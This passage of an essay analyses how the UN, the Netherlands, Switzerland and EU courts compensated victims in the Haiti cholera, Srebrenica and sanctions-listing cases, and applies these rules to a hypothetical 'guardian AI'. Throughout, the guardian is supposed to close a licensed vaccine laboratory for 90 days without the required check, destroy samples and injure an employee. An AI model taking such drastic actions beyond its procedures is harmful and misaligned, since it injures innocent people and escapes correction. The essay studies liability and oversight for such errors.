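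The United Nations report of 1997 gave several reasons for such limits. Evidence disappears, and staff who know what happened leave when a mission closes. Money for claims comes out of the funds for peacekeeping. A host country that agrees to a mission also benefits from it, so it should bear part of the risk and pay any further compensation that seems fair. This last reason is weak in Haiti's case, because the government was poor and the victims had no say in the agreement. It would be even weaker for a guardian AI, since the laboratory's country would share the benefit with the rest of the world.

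The six-month limit could also expire before victims learn who harmed them. According to the United Nations report, most national laws count the time from when victims know, or should know, who was responsible. The report's own proposal counts it from when they learn of the harm. Haitians knew at once that they had cholera, but the experts did not report on its source for about six months. Although the UN refused the claims on policy grounds, a stricter official could have rejected many of the first victims' claims as late. If a guardian AI acted secretly, for example by freezing an account through a bank, its victims might not learn who was responsible until the limit had passed.

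The limits do not apply to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. In those cases, under the 1997 report, the UN must pay without a ceiling and may then recover the money from the person or country at fault. The sewage claim might conceivably have fallen under this exception, which gave the UN another reason not to let a tribunal hear it.

### The fears behind the refusal

Alston thinks the legal argument was mostly a cover for practical fears, including the fear that compensating the victims would weaken the UN's immunity. The UN has good reason to value its immunity, because a hostile government could otherwise use its own courts to paralyse a mission, and Alston wants to keep it. He argues that an organization can pay victims without submitting to a court, and that refusing every remedy gives judges a reason to attack the immunity.

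The UN's fear had some basis. In a later cholera suit, *LaVenture et al v United Nations*, victims argued that the UN had waived its immunity by repeatedly stating that it would accept liability for its peacekeepers. But section 2 requires an express waiver in a particular case, so a general promise to pay should not count as one. The UN can also state in any settlement that it is not waiving its immunity, as it did when it settled claims from the Congo with Belgium in 1965.

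Officials also worried that one payment would set a bad precedent and encourage many other claims. Alston replies that if the UN expects so many claims, it must have refused many people unfairly. That doesn't quite follow, because many of the claims could be weak, and weak claims can also be expensive to investigate. The 1996 UN report describes a growing number of frivolous claims and landlords who wanted the UN to refurbish war-damaged buildings. Still, a claims board can reject weak claims one by one.

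Another fear was that countries would stop sending troops if a settlement embarrassed them. Alston thinks an unresolved scandal embarrasses them more, and he suggests insurance so that the country whose soldiers made the mistake does not have to pay for it.

The fear of bankruptcy was supported by the most impressive figure. The plaintiffs in New York asked for $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. For 9,145 deaths and 779,212 illnesses, that comes to about $39.9 billion, almost five times what the UN spends on peacekeeping in a year.

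Nearly 98 percent of this sum was for people who fell ill, and the UN's rules would have greatly reduced it. Paying the full ceiling of $50,000 for every death would have cost about $457 million, less than 6 percent of a year's peacekeeping budget. Most payments would have been well below the ceiling because they depend on economic losses at local rates. At an income of $2.42 a day, Haiti's national poverty line, a patient would lose $34 in earnings over two weeks of illness, which comes to about $26 million for everyone who fell ill. Twenty years of lost support would come to about $17,700 per death, or $162 million in all. Medical bills and higher incomes would add to both figures, but the total would probably have been hundreds of millions of dollars, not tens of billions.

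That total is low partly because the rules pay poor people less for the same harm. This is unfair, and if the same rules applied to a guardian AI, its operating body would have a financial incentive to risk mistakes in Haiti rather than in Switzerland.

A lump-sum agreement could have kept costs predictable. After the UN's operation in the Congo in the early 1960s, Belgians submitted about 1,400 claims. According to the United Nations report of 1996, the UN accepted 581 of them and agreed with Belgium on a single payment of $1.5 million, or about $2,600 per accepted claim. But the Belgians had an advantage over the Haitians because their government took up their claims and owed the UN about $3.2 million in unpaid dues, from which the settlement could be deducted.

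Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) makes perhaps the most sensible case for the UN. In this lawyer's view, the appeal court's decision showed that Alston was wrong to call the UN's position "legally indefensible," but the UN, having protected the principle of immunity, ought now to offer the victims some process. The argument for offering a process is right, but the criticism of Alston is only half right, because the court upheld the immunity in section 2, while his main legal complaint was about section 29.

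### An apology without the money

On 19 August 2016, the day after the appeal court ruled, the UN announced a new approach to cholera in Haiti. Someone had leaked a draft of Alston's report to the press shortly before. The UN accepted a "moral responsibility" to the victims and promised them material help, but it continued to deny any legal responsibility.

In a speech to the General Assembly on 1 December, partly in Haitian Creole, Secretary-General Ban said the UN was "profoundly sorry for our role" (*Secretary-General Apologizes for United Nations Role in Haiti Cholera Epidemic*). He regretted that it "did not do enough" about the outbreak and its spread. Pulse's *UN apologizes for role in 2010 cholera outbreak* pointed out that he never mentioned who had brought the disease. This is like apologizing to the laboratory's owner for a slow reopening without saying that the accusation was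 false.

Ban asked for about $400 million over two years, all from voluntary donations. Third World Network reported that half was for treating and preventing cholera and half for helping those it had hurt most. Ban insisted that money for victims must not compete with money for stopping the disease. That priority is easy to defend, because vaccines and clean water might keep others from becoming victims, but it meant that existing victims would be paid last, from a fund that might never raise enough money.

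Donors had given $21.9 million to the UN's trust fund for cholera in Haiti by the end of 2025, according to the UN Development Programme's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds*. That is 5.5 percent of the target, or about $28 for each recorded infection. The United States gave $10 million through its aid agency, Nepal gave $5,237, and Belize, Grenada and Palau gave $79 each. Nobody contributed in 2025, and the fund held 56 cents at the end of that year.

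Haiti did get help outside the fund. Ban reported that the World Bank had committed $50 million to water and sanitation in 2015 and 2016, with $20 million more to come. The Inter-American Development Bank had committed over $95 million in six years and planned another $62 million. These projects probably prevented some illness, but they were development aid rather than compensation, because they served everyone, not only victims, and some began before the UN had accepted even a moral responsibility.

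Ban's plan left open whether to pay victims' families directly. He said the UN would have to identify the dead and their relatives, and would need enough money for a meaningful fixed sum per death. A later study by the Haitian research institute INURED concluded that combining individual payments with community projects was possible and desirable. The trust fund's accounts list transfers only to UN and allied health bodies, not to victims. They do not show how those bodies spent the money, but any institution that had paid thousands of families would have had good reason to announce it.

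The decision to call the responsibility moral rather than legal may have hurt the victims more than any other. The 1997 United Nations report explains that the General Assembly can legally require members to share the organization's expenses, and the UN has paid ordinary claims against peacekeepers this way. If the UN had accepted a legal debt, the Assembly could have added it to those compulsory dues. Because the UN accepted only a moral debt, compensation depended on donations. Alston had noted that states had agreed to pay only 18 percent of the $2.2 billion that Haiti's earlier cholera plan required, and he asked why they would now give more if the UN admitted no legal responsibility. His doubt was justified, although an admission might not have raised all the money, since other disasters were competing for the same donations. The body that operates a guardian AI should therefore collect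 money for compensation from its members in advance, as part of what they pay to run the guardian.

The UN did better at preventing another such outbreak. The United Nations report on the new approach says that troops and police on its missions must now be vaccinated against cholera. Audits of waste management in seven missions produced 12 critical recommendations, and by October 2016 the auditors had confirmed that the missions had carried out all of them. These reforms protect people near future camps but don't help Haitian families who have already lost a parent.

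### Would a guardian's mistake count as necessary?

A guardian's operating body would probably prefer another of the UN's defences, "operational necessity." The UN denies liability for damage caused by necessary action in carrying out its mandate. A 1996 UN report lets the force commander decide what is necessary, but sets four conditions. A guardian could meet some of these much more easily than others.

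**The commander must sincerely believe that the action is necessary.** A guardian acting at the one-in-2,500 threshold could meet this condition and still expect to find vaccine. Testing for good faith is useful when a soldier might be acting out of spite or greed, but it is a poor way to judge whether a cautious machine is treating people fairly.

The most demanding condition is that the action must be strictly necessary, with little or no time for a less destructive one. A superintelligence could compare thousands of options in the few minutes a human commander may have to think. It would still have to wait for inspectors to reach the building, so a closure of a few days might qualify, but one of 90 days would not, because someone could have opened the freezers in the first week.

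**The action must follow an operational plan and not be a rash individual decision.** A guardian would nearly always meet this condition, since it acts as its design and instructions lead it to. It would meet it even if a design flaw made it close every vaccine laboratory in the world, which is far worse than one soldier's rash decision. A better condition for a guardian would require it to follow procedures that people had approved in advance, including checking the register.

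**The damage must be proportional to what the goal strictly requires.** A guardian can't excuse unlimited damage by pointing to the billion-dollar attack it feared. If it could have sealed the doors and left the freezers running, destroying the samples was more than the goal required.

These are fairly strict conditions, and the 90-day closure would fail at least one of them. But the UN applies them to its own actions. A commander decides that the action is necessary, and then a board of UN officials decides whether to accept that. If a guardian judged whether its own action was necessary and its operating body reviewed that judgment, even strict conditions might protect nobody. An outside tribunal would need to see what alternatives the guardian considered and when.

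The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the UN's rule on buildings. A mission may lawfully take over private premises if it cannot get any other way, but according to the 1996 report it must still pay the owner a fair rent. So the UN pays when peacekeepers need a house as a barracks, but may pay nothing when they need to knock down its wall. The judges who made the shipping company pay for the dock in Minnesota would presumably have required payment for both. The rule on buildings is the better model for a guardian because it requires compensation even when the action was justified.

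### The laboratory under the UN's rules

Suppose that the UN's rules applied to the vaccine laboratory, and that its building would rent for $10,000 a month. The closest match for the owner's lost business is the rule on occupied premises, under which the UN pays rent but not lost profits. For ninety days, the owner would receive $30,000 instead of $300,000. Even this is uncertain, because the guardian shut the building but did not occupy it.

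For personal property, the rules cover the reasonable cost of repair or replacement. A generous board might accept $100,000 for the samples, while a strict one might find that they have no replacement cost because nobody can replace them. The employee would reach the $50,000 limit and get nothing for pain.

| Loss | Actual amount | Ordinary carelessness | Operational necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
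| Owner's earnings | $300,000 | $30,000 as rent | $30,000 as rent |
| Samples | $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | Nothing |
| Employee's medical costs and lost wages | $120,000 | Up to $50,000 | Nothing |
| Employee's pain | No market price | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Total** | **$520,000** | **Up to $180,000** | **$30,000** |

Whether operational necessity would defeat the employee's injury claim depends on which text applies. The 1996 report describes an exemption for property damage, which would not affect the claim. The standard clause in the 1997 report extends the exemption to injury, illness and death. Under that clause, an employee who knew nothing about a real weapons plot would get nothing for being hurt in a justified raid, although this is one of the strongest claims anyone could have against a guardian. If the guardian had been grossly negligent by recklessly ignoring the register, the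 ceiling would no longer apply and both victims could claim their full losses.

The owner would also have little time to claim. The six months would probably start when the guardian closed the laboratory, so about half of that time would be gone before it reopened. The rules deal only with money, so they would not entitle the owner to a public statement of innocence.

All of these sums depend on somebody agreeing to consider the claim. If the operating body followed the UN's example in Haiti, it could reply that closing laboratories is a matter of security policy, and the owner and the employee would get nothing. They would then have to find someone to sue who doesn't have immunity.

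## Srebrenica, where the UN was immune and the Netherlands paid

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica, a Bosnian town that the UN had declared a safe area, and murdered thousands of Muslim men. The peacekeepers there were a Dutch battalion known as Dutchbat. A foundation called the Mothers of Srebrenica sued both the UN and the Netherlands in The Hague on behalf of victims' relatives. The UN had immunity but the Netherlands did not, and in 2019 its highest court held it liable for a tenth of the losses suffered by the relatives of about 350 of the men.

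### Why the UN did not have to answer

The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the UN's immunity under its 1946 Convention applied even when the UN was accused of failing to prevent genocide. The relatives then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the Netherlands had denied them access to a court.

Their best precedent was *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two British programmers worked at the European Space Agency's centre in Darmstadt, on loan from private firms. When the work ended, they claimed that German labour law had made them employees of the agency, but the German courts held that the agency was immune. The Strasbourg judges said it mattered whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The judges found that they did, because they could go to the agency's own appeals board and perhaps claim damages from the firms that had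 lent them out, so Germany had not violated their right to a court.

The relatives had no such alternative against the UN, which had never set up a claims commission for Bosnia. The Strasbourg court still rejected their complaint in 2013, holding that immunity can be lawful even when victims have no other remedy. The programmers' case was about employment, but Srebrenica involved a military operation under the Security Council's powers to keep the peace. The court reasoned that if national courts could judge such operations, single states could interfere with the UN's most important work.

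That fear is reasonable, but the court's answer gives the strongest immunity to the operations in which mistakes are most likely to kill people. It would also hurt a guardian's victims, because a guardian exists to close suspected weapons workshops. The owner of the vaccine laboratory might be refused a hearing, even though a cleaner in a wage dispute with the operating body might get one under *Waite and Kennedy*.

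### Who controlled the Dutch soldiers

The relatives accused Dutchbat of doing too little to stop the attack and then of helping with an evacuation in which the Serbs took the men away. The Netherlands could be held liable only for what its soldiers did on its behalf, but they were serving under the UN flag.

When a state lends troops to an international organization, lawyers determine who is responsible for an act by asking who had effective control over it. The Dutch Supreme Court applied this test in 2013 in a case brought by Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter. Dutchbat had let him stay in its compound but sent his father and brother away, and Serb forces killed them. The court held the Netherlands responsible because the Dutch government had been closely involved in running the evacuation. It added that an act can be attributed to both a state and the UN, so it did not have to decide whether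 the UN also had control, and the UN's immunity did not protect the Netherlands.

The Mothers of Srebrenica had a harder case because much of their complaint was about the days before the evacuation, when the UN was making the decisions. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019), the UN's commander estimated in 1993 that deterring attacks on Bosnia's safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops. The Security Council settled for about 7,600 and the threat of air attacks. A request for air support needed approval from UN offices in Tuzla, Sarajevo and Zagreb, and then from NATO. The court held that the Netherlands was not liable for anything that led to the fall of Srebrenica.

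After the town fell on 11 July, about 25,000 people fled to Dutchbat, and the UN and the Dutch government decided to evacuate them. Dutchbat had been acting for the UN, but the judges held that the Netherlands had effective control over what it did from the time of that decision.

### A ten percent chance of survival

By the evening of 12 July, Dutchbat knew that the Serbs were separating the men from the other refugees and might well abuse and kill them. It kept helping with the evacuation the next morning. The court's summary, *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019), explains why this help was not wrongful toward the refugees outside the compound. The men there had nowhere to hide, so the Serbs would have taken them with or without Dutch help, and the soldiers were keeping women and children from being trampled.

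About 5,000 more refugees were inside the compound, including some 350 men whom the Serbs had not seen. Dutchbat could have offered these men the choice of staying behind, but it did not. The judges held that this was wrongful, because the soldiers knew the danger and should have done everything possible to prevent it.

The courts still had to decide what would have happened if the men had stayed. The Hague District Court (2014) had held the state liable for the relatives' full loss. The Hague Court of Appeal reduced this to 30 percent (*The Netherlands partially liable for losses of Mothers of Srebrenica*, 2017), and the Supreme Court to 10 percent. The Supreme Court reasoned that the Serbs would almost certainly have found the men during an inspection and done everything they could to get them out, and that Dutchbat had little hope of effective help from abroad. These are good reasons to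 think the men's chance of survival was small, but not to put it at 10 percent rather than 5 or 20.

In many countries, claimants must normally show that the defendant's wrong more likely than not caused their loss, and if they succeed they recover all of it. Under that rule every one of these families would have received nothing. When a court compensates for the loss of a chance, it uses a different calculation:

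compensation = loss × (chance of avoiding the loss if the defendant had acted properly − chance the victim actually had)

If a family's loss was €100,000 and the man's chance of escape fell from 10 percent to practically zero, the family would receive €10,000. Over all 350 men, this amounts to paying in full for 35 deaths, compared with 105 at the appeal court's 30 percent.

The men would probably have survived or died together, since a search that found one of them would have found most of the others. So there was roughly a nine-in-ten chance that Dutchbat's failure made no difference and a one-in-ten chance that it caused 350 deaths. Paying every family a tenth of its damages charges the state the right amount on average, which should encourage it to take care. But every family receives the wrong amount, because it should get full damages if the failure caused the death and nothing if it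 didn't. This is still better than paying no one on the grounds that nobody can know what would have happened.

In 2021 the Dutch government opened a compensation scheme that offered €15,000 to widows and €10,000 to other close relatives. Because these were fixed amounts rather than a tenth of each family's actual loss, thousands of bereaved people did not have to prove what a husband or son would have earned.

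### When a lost chance would help a guardian's victims

Suppose the guardian closed the vaccine laboratory without first making the required check of the register. Suppose also that the register was so out of date that a check would have had only a 60 percent chance of showing the laboratory's licence and preventing the closure. The owner would recover 60 percent of $400,000, or $240,000. The employee would recover $72,000 of the $120,000 in medical costs and lost wages, plus an amount for pain.

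The operating body would argue for a lower figure, as the Netherlands did, but a tribunal could test its argument in a way that was impossible for Srebrenica. If the body has kept a copy of the guardian and a record of the information the guardian had, engineers could rerun the decision with the check included, perhaps a thousand times, and count the closures. The treaty should require the body to keep both. An outside expert should run the test, because otherwise the defendant would supply the number used to set how much it pays.

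The same calculation works for opportunities lost because of the closure. If the laboratory had a 20 percent chance of winning a contract worth $1 million in profit, and the closure ended that chance, the owner's lost chance was worth $200,000. Judges would have to check that the $300,000 in lost earnings did not already include part of that amount.

But the method works only if the defendant acted wrongly. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly, and after a reasonable mistake the two are the same. An owner whose laboratory the guardian mistakenly closed on good evidence would have to rely on something like Nozick's principle.

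A tribunal also should not use the method to deal with doubts about guilt. If the guardian stopped ten people over suspicious purchases and nine were innocent, paying each of them 90 percent of their losses would underpay the nine and compensate a plotter. Whether a person was plotting is a fact about the past, even if it is hard to prove, and a tribunal should decide it one way or the other.

### An organization that lost its immunity and won anyway

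In *Jam v. IFC*, a group of Indian fishermen and farmers overcame the immunity of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, but still lost their case. The IFC had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat. The villagers said the plant had ruined their water and their catch, and that the IFC had failed to enforce the environmental conditions of its own loan.

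The US Supreme Court ruled for them in 2019 by seven votes to one. It held that a 1945 statute gives international organizations only as much immunity as foreign governments have, and American law has long allowed people to sue foreign governments over commercial activities. But the activity must be closely enough connected to the United States. Lower courts decided that the case was really about how a company had built and run a plant in India, and they dismissed it in 2020 and again in 2021. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in 2022.

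The laboratory's owner would probably do no better. The Supreme Court noted that the 1945 statute only sets a default and that a treaty can give an organization more immunity, as the UN's treaty does. Even without such a treaty, the exception for commercial activity would not apply, because shutting a building to prevent an attack is police work.

### The 2026 draft guidelines

The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law, has been working on this conflict between immunity and access to a court. According to *Arbitrating disputes with international organisations and some access to justice issues* (2024), international tribunals are little help to victims because they are rarely open to claims by private people against organizations. Reinisch (2025) noted in *Third report on the settlement of disputes* that several governments had warned that immunity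 could deny people justice. On 29 May 2026 the Commission adopted a full set of 12 draft guidelines on first reading.

In *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, Fife (2026) explained the choices behind the guidelines as chair of the drafting committee. Guideline 9, addressed to states, provides that an organization's immunity "is to be respected." The phrase is a compromise between members who wanted "shall," because states have binding duties to respect immunity, and members who wanted "should," because guidelines only recommend. The phrase covers the seizure of assets as well as lawsuits.

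In return, Guideline 10 requires organizations to try to settle their disputes with private parties, and they "shall make provision for appropriate modes" of doing so. This is a duty to make a proper effort and does not guarantee a settlement. The guideline's wording comes from section 29 of the UN's 1946 Convention, but it omits the limit to private law disputes that the UN used against the Haitian claimants.

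Under guideline 11, people should have wider access to a court or to "reasonable alternative means," the phrase from *Waite and Kennedy*. These may include arbitration, an administrative tribunal or even an ombudsperson, but they must be effective and not amount to a denial of justice. Organizations do not have to waive their immunity. Guideline 12 requires any body that judges claims to meet the procedural requirements of the rule of law and human rights.

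Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal*, had criticized an earlier draft from inside the Commission. He pointed out that letting the parties choose freely how to settle a dispute favours the stronger side. Arbitration costs too much for most workers or villagers, and organizations often create their own claims boards and sometimes appoint the members. He also wanted the text to require that people can use the procedure in practice, whatever their money, language or location. The drafting committee partly accepted his criticism. Under guideline 8, the parties are now to take account of any "disparity between them," and guideline 10 is new. But Fife describes no ban on an organization choosing its own judges, so a lot depends on how strictly people read guideline 12.

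None of this is binding, even the sentences that use "shall." The UN and its members already have binding duties under the 1946 Convention, but an organization whose treaties do not require it to offer claimants a way to settle disputes has only this advice.

The text may also change, because governments and organizations can comment before the Commission revises the guidelines on a second reading. The Commission adopted the explanatory commentaries on 23 July, according to the International Law Commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026), and the General Assembly's legal committee debated the Commission's work from 26 to 28 October. Even the final version will be a recommendation unless states write it into a treaty. The founders of a guardian could do that, preferably replacing the duty to try with a duty to give every claimant a decision by a fixed date.

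### When member states must answer or pay

The relatives of the 350 men received some compensation because soldiers from a particular country had done the wrong, and that country could not claim immunity in its own courts. The laboratory's owner might look for a similar defendant among the operating body's member states, but membership alone is not enough to make a state liable. When the International Tin Council, an organization of governments that propped up the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, English courts refused to make its members pay its debts.

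The Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organizations set out some exceptions. The articles are not a treaty, though courts sometimes rely on them. Under article 61, a state is responsible if it gets around one of its own obligations by causing an organization to do what the state itself may not. For example, a government that had promised in a treaty to give laboratory owners a hearing before closing their laboratories would be responsible if it pushed the guardian into closing one without a hearing.

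Article 62 makes a member state responsible for an organization's wrongful act if the state has accepted responsibility towards the victim or led the victim to rely on its doing so. The state's responsibility is presumed to be secondary, so the victim should go to the organization first. A government that told nervous scientists "we will make good any mistake" might be responsible under this article.

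Under article 40, the organization must take appropriate steps under its own rules to get the money for compensation from its members, and the members must do whatever those rules require to let it pay. If the operating body's treaty obliges members to cover compensation, they must do so. If the treaty does not mention compensation, article 40 adds very little. Either way, the article does not let the laboratory's owner claim the money from a member state.

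States that lend something to a guardian could also be liable for what they do themselves, but this depends on what they lend:

- An engineer who works full time for the operating body and takes orders only from it acts for that body. The engineer's home country would normally owe nothing for a mistake.
- A country that hosts the guardian's computers does not answer for every closure they calculate. Under article 58, it must knowingly help with a wrongful act, and the act must also be one that would be wrongful if the country did it itself. Supplying electricity to a data centre would hardly count, but continuing to do so after learning that a flaw was closing every vaccine laboratory might.
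- Lent police are the closest match to Dutchbat. If the guardian orders them to seal the laboratory and they simply obey, the closure belongs to the operating body. If their own commander decides to break down a door and injures the employee, the employee has a good claim against the country that sent them, probably in that country's own courts, since a foreign state usually has immunity elsewhere.

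In the Nuhanović case, the appeal court in The Hague considered both who gave the orders and who had the power to prevent the soldiers' conduct. On that reasoning, a country that keeps a switch to stop its police or its computers from obeying the guardian takes on more legal risk than one that hands over control completely. This is an awkward result, because human control of this kind is what people worried about an all-powerful guardian should want most.

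A treaty could require members to guarantee unpaid awards whether or not they controlled the act, which would remove the incentive to give up control. If each state's share matched its contribution to the guardian's budget, a country that paid 10 percent of the budget would guarantee $52,000 of the $520,000 that the laboratory's closure cost, and giving up control would not reduce that amount.

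## People and firms wrongly placed on sanctions lists

A sanctions list harms people by working as intended, which makes it a closer match for a guardian AI than the peacekeepers in Haiti and Srebrenica, who harmed people by doing their job badly. A committee of the UN Security Council lists people it links to al-Qaeda or Islamic State, and every state must then freeze their money and refuse them entry. Because the aim is prevention, the committee can list someone no court has convicted. It relies on information from governments, much of it secret, and sometimes lists the wrong person.

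### What removal from the UN list gives

At first, only a government could ask the committee to remove a name. Since the end of 2006, listed people have been able to make the request themselves. The UN later appointed an Ombudsperson, who examines their requests and recommends whether to grant them. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the whole committee agrees to keep the name or a member takes the question to the Security Council.

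The Ombudsperson's position is weak. When the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati resigned from the post, he complained that it lacked institutional independence, according to Swissinfo's *The bizarre case of Youssef Nada* (2021). His contract gave him neither diplomatic status nor health insurance.

Removal from the list is a form of restitution, because it unfreezes any remaining money and lifts the travel ban. The Ombudsperson cannot award compensation, and the UN's immunity prevents people from suing it in national courts, so anyone who wants compensation for the years they spent on the list has to sue a state.

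### Two attempts to make a state pay

Youssef Nada, an Egyptian-born businessman, sought a remedy in Switzerland. He lived in Campione d'Italia, an Italian enclave of 1.6 square kilometres inside Switzerland, and owned a bank called Al Taqwa with an office in nearby Lugano. On 7 November 2001 police searched his house and bank, and President George W. Bush said Al Taqwa had helped al-Qaeda move money. The UN listed Nada two days later. He lost access to his accounts, and the bank closed. Because Switzerland had to refuse him entry, he eventually could not leave the enclave.

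A Swiss prosecutor closed the criminal investigation of Nada in May 2005 after finding the accusations unsubstantiated, but the sanctions continued. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), Swiss officials told him that they could not remove a name that was still on the UN's list, and that only his country of citizenship or residence could ask the UN to remove it. He applied to the UN himself in 2007, but it refused to remove his name or tell him which country had proposed it and which one opposed its removal. The UN finally took him off the list in September 2009, after nearly eight years. Swissinfo reports that he received no hearing, explanation or apology.

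Switzerland paid him some money for the investigation, but not for the listing. In 2005 a court criticized the prosecutor's delays and ordered the office to pay him 3,000 francs in damages, according to Swissinfo. He then sued for more than 27 million francs in financial losses. The judges found no justification for that sum, the Associated Press reported in *A Swiss court awarded 5,950 Swiss francs ($4,845) in compensation*, and the 5,950 francs they gave him was less than he owed in court costs.

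The Strasbourg court ruled unanimously for Nada in 2012, holding that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy. Three judges thought that Switzerland had no choice about applying the sanctions, but they agreed that it should have done more to soften the effects on an elderly man in poor health who was stuck in an enclave. Nada had not asked for damages, so the court awarded none. He had claimed £75,000 in legal fees, and the court gave him €30,000 towards them.

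Nada had more success against the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, which had accused him in the 1990s of financing Hamas. In 2011 he won his libel case and received compensation. He has said that Bush's public accusation hurt him more than all the problems that followed, but suing for libel over that accusation would have been much harder.

Abousfian Abdelrazik, a Canadian citizen, is still waiting to learn whether Canada will have to compensate him. Sudan arrested him in 2003 while he was visiting his sick mother, and he says Sudanese officials tortured him. According to the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Letter of Support for Abousfian Abdelrazik* (2026), Canada's police and intelligence service cleared him of any link to terrorism in 2007. The UN still kept him on its sanctions list until 2011.

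Abdelrazik sued Canada in 2009. *Abdelrazik wipes away tears in court* (Bronskill, 2024) reported that he was asking for 27 million Canadian dollars and accusing officials of arranging his imprisonment and obstructing his return. The government agreed to mediation in 2018 but withdrew the day before it was due to begin. On the day the trial should have started that September, the government asked for more time to review documents. The judge agreed but made the government pay his costs of preparing for trial. The trial began in 2024, and as of 26 June 2026, about 17 years after he sued, he still had no judgment.

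Canada's main defence, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME, is that Sudan detained Abdelrazik and that Canada never requested or condoned any mistreatment. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group replies that the government has admitted supplying questions to his Sudanese interrogators. Even if Abdelrazik wins, most of the money would be for his detention and exile, since the listing is only a small part of his complaint.

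### What a claimant must prove in the EU

The European Union also keeps sanctions lists, and its own courts can order its institutions to pay damages. A claimant there does not have to overcome an immunity but must prove three things:

1. **A sufficiently serious breach.** The institution must have clearly and gravely overstepped the limits on its discretion. If the law left it little or no choice, breaking the rule may be enough.
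2. **Actual damage.** The loss must be real and certain.
3. **A causal link.** The loss must follow directly enough from the breach.

According to the American Society of International Law, Safa Nicu Sepahan, an Iranian company that works on electricity projects, was the first to win money from the EU's General Court for a wrongful sanctions listing. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, listed the company in May 2011 for supposedly helping Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2014 the court annulled the listing and ordered the Council to pay the company €50,000.

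The company met the first condition because the Council had not checked its facts or gathered evidence for its accusation. The court had found the same failure in many other recent cases, as European Sanctions' *EU court awards damages for 1st time in a sanctions case* (2014) pointed out. Many other people and firms that had won annulments could presumably have met the first condition too, though they would still have had to prove their losses.

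Safa Nicu asked for €7.66 million plus interest, including €2 million for damage to its reputation. The court awarded it €50,000 for reputational damage and nothing for lost business. Both sides appealed, the company to recover its business losses and the Council to avoid paying anything. The EU's highest court dismissed both appeals in May 2017, according to the law firm Gherson.

Lost business is hard to prove even when a listing has obviously hurt a firm. The firm has to show that a customer would have placed an order, that the listing stopped it, and how much profit the order would have brought. A written cancellation that gives the listing as the reason is good evidence, but the firm has no evidence if the customer simply stops calling. An Iranian company had more difficulty because other sanctions on Iran were also frightening customers away.

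Nada's bank would have been an even harder case. It had lost heavily in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, so a defendant could argue that it might have failed anyway. Within about two weeks in 2001, a Swiss prosecutor also opened an investigation, the United States froze the bank's assets and the UN put Nada on its list. Any one of these could have ruined a bank, so each authority could blame the other two. A treaty could prevent this by making each authority that wrongly acted on the same false accusation liable for the whole loss, and letting them divide the bill among themselves.

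Judges have much more freedom when setting compensation for damage to reputation, because claimants aren't expected to document the amount. Once judges are satisfied that the harm happened, they can choose a sum that seems fair. This helps claimants who have no paperwork, but it also makes it hard to explain why Safa Nicu received €50,000 and not €500,000.

### Is annulment enough?

The Council's best argument against compensating people for damage to their reputation is that annulment already repairs it. An annulment is a finding, as official and public as the listing, that the accusation had no proper basis. It also cancels the listing from the start, whereas the UN's removal of a name only ends the sanctions, so people can still suspect that they were justified. Someone who mainly wants to be cleared may value a judgment more than money.

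This argument succeeded against Mahmoud Jannatian, whom the EU had listed in connection with Iran. He asked for €40,000, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber)*. The legal magazine Counsel reported that the judges refused because he had not shown any actual damage, and that they considered their ruling that the listing was unlawful to be adequate compensation in any case.

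The argument that annulling a listing is sufficient redress failed against Safa Nicu because the listing had changed how other companies treated the firm, and most of those companies were outside the EU. An EU court's judgment may not persuade a supplier elsewhere to resume business. The argument also failed against Fereydoun Mahmoudian, whose electrical equipment company, Fulmen, the EU had listed in 2010. According to Tehran Bureau, he and the company stayed on the list for more than three years. The General Court ruled in 2019 that annulment alone could not repair the harm to him, and awarded him €71,000 for non-financial harm.

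Safa Nicu and Mahmoudian had the stronger argument. A finding of unlawfulness is a form of redress and can help restore a reputation, but only among people who hear about it and believe it. It does not replace income that a firm has already lost. The result in Safa Nicu's case is therefore rather odd, because the company received money for harm to its reputation, which annulment had at least partly repaired, but nothing for lost business, which annulment could not repair. The difference makes sense given the evidence, but it leaves the larger part of the claim unpaid.

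A claimant gets even less when a court finds only that the procedure was unfair. Switzerland had frozen Al-Dulimi's assets under UN sanctions, and the European Court of Human Rights held that Swiss judges should have checked that the listing was not arbitrary. It awarded him nothing because it saw no connection between the missing review and a financial loss that was still "purely hypothetical," according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi case*. His assets stayed frozen while he sought a new decision.

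The refusal is defensible because a proper review might have confirmed the listing. But if the review later cleared someone in his position, the loss would no longer be hypothetical. A court could then award damages for the lost chance of an earlier release, as the Dutch judges did for the lost chance of survival of the men of Srebrenica.

### The laboratory under the EU test

If the guardian skipped the required check of the register, the laboratory's owner should meet the first condition, because closing a vaccine laboratory without looking up its licence is much like listing a company without gathering evidence.

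The owner's $300,000 in lost earnings would also be easier to prove than Safa Nicu's lost contracts. A closed laboratory cannot work for anybody, so the cause of its losses during the 90 days is plain, whereas a company on a sanctions list may keep some customers and has to explain why each of the others left. The owner would still have to prove the amount. Suppose signed orders would have brought in $180,000 of the lost profit, and customers who usually buy at that time of year the other $120,000. The signed orders are strong evidence, but a strict court might reject the rest as uncertain, even though past sales make it likely that most of those customers would have bought something.

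If customers stay away after the laboratory reopens, its owner has the same difficulty as a sanctioned company in showing why they left. Some might have left because of the accusation and others because a competitor was cheaper. The treaty could presume that customers who left during the closure or soon afterwards did so because of it, unless the operating body proves otherwise. This would sometimes overpay the owner, but the body's mistake made it impossible to observe what those customers would otherwise have done. The guardian's surveillance might also show why they left, and a tribunal could order the body to hand over that evidence.

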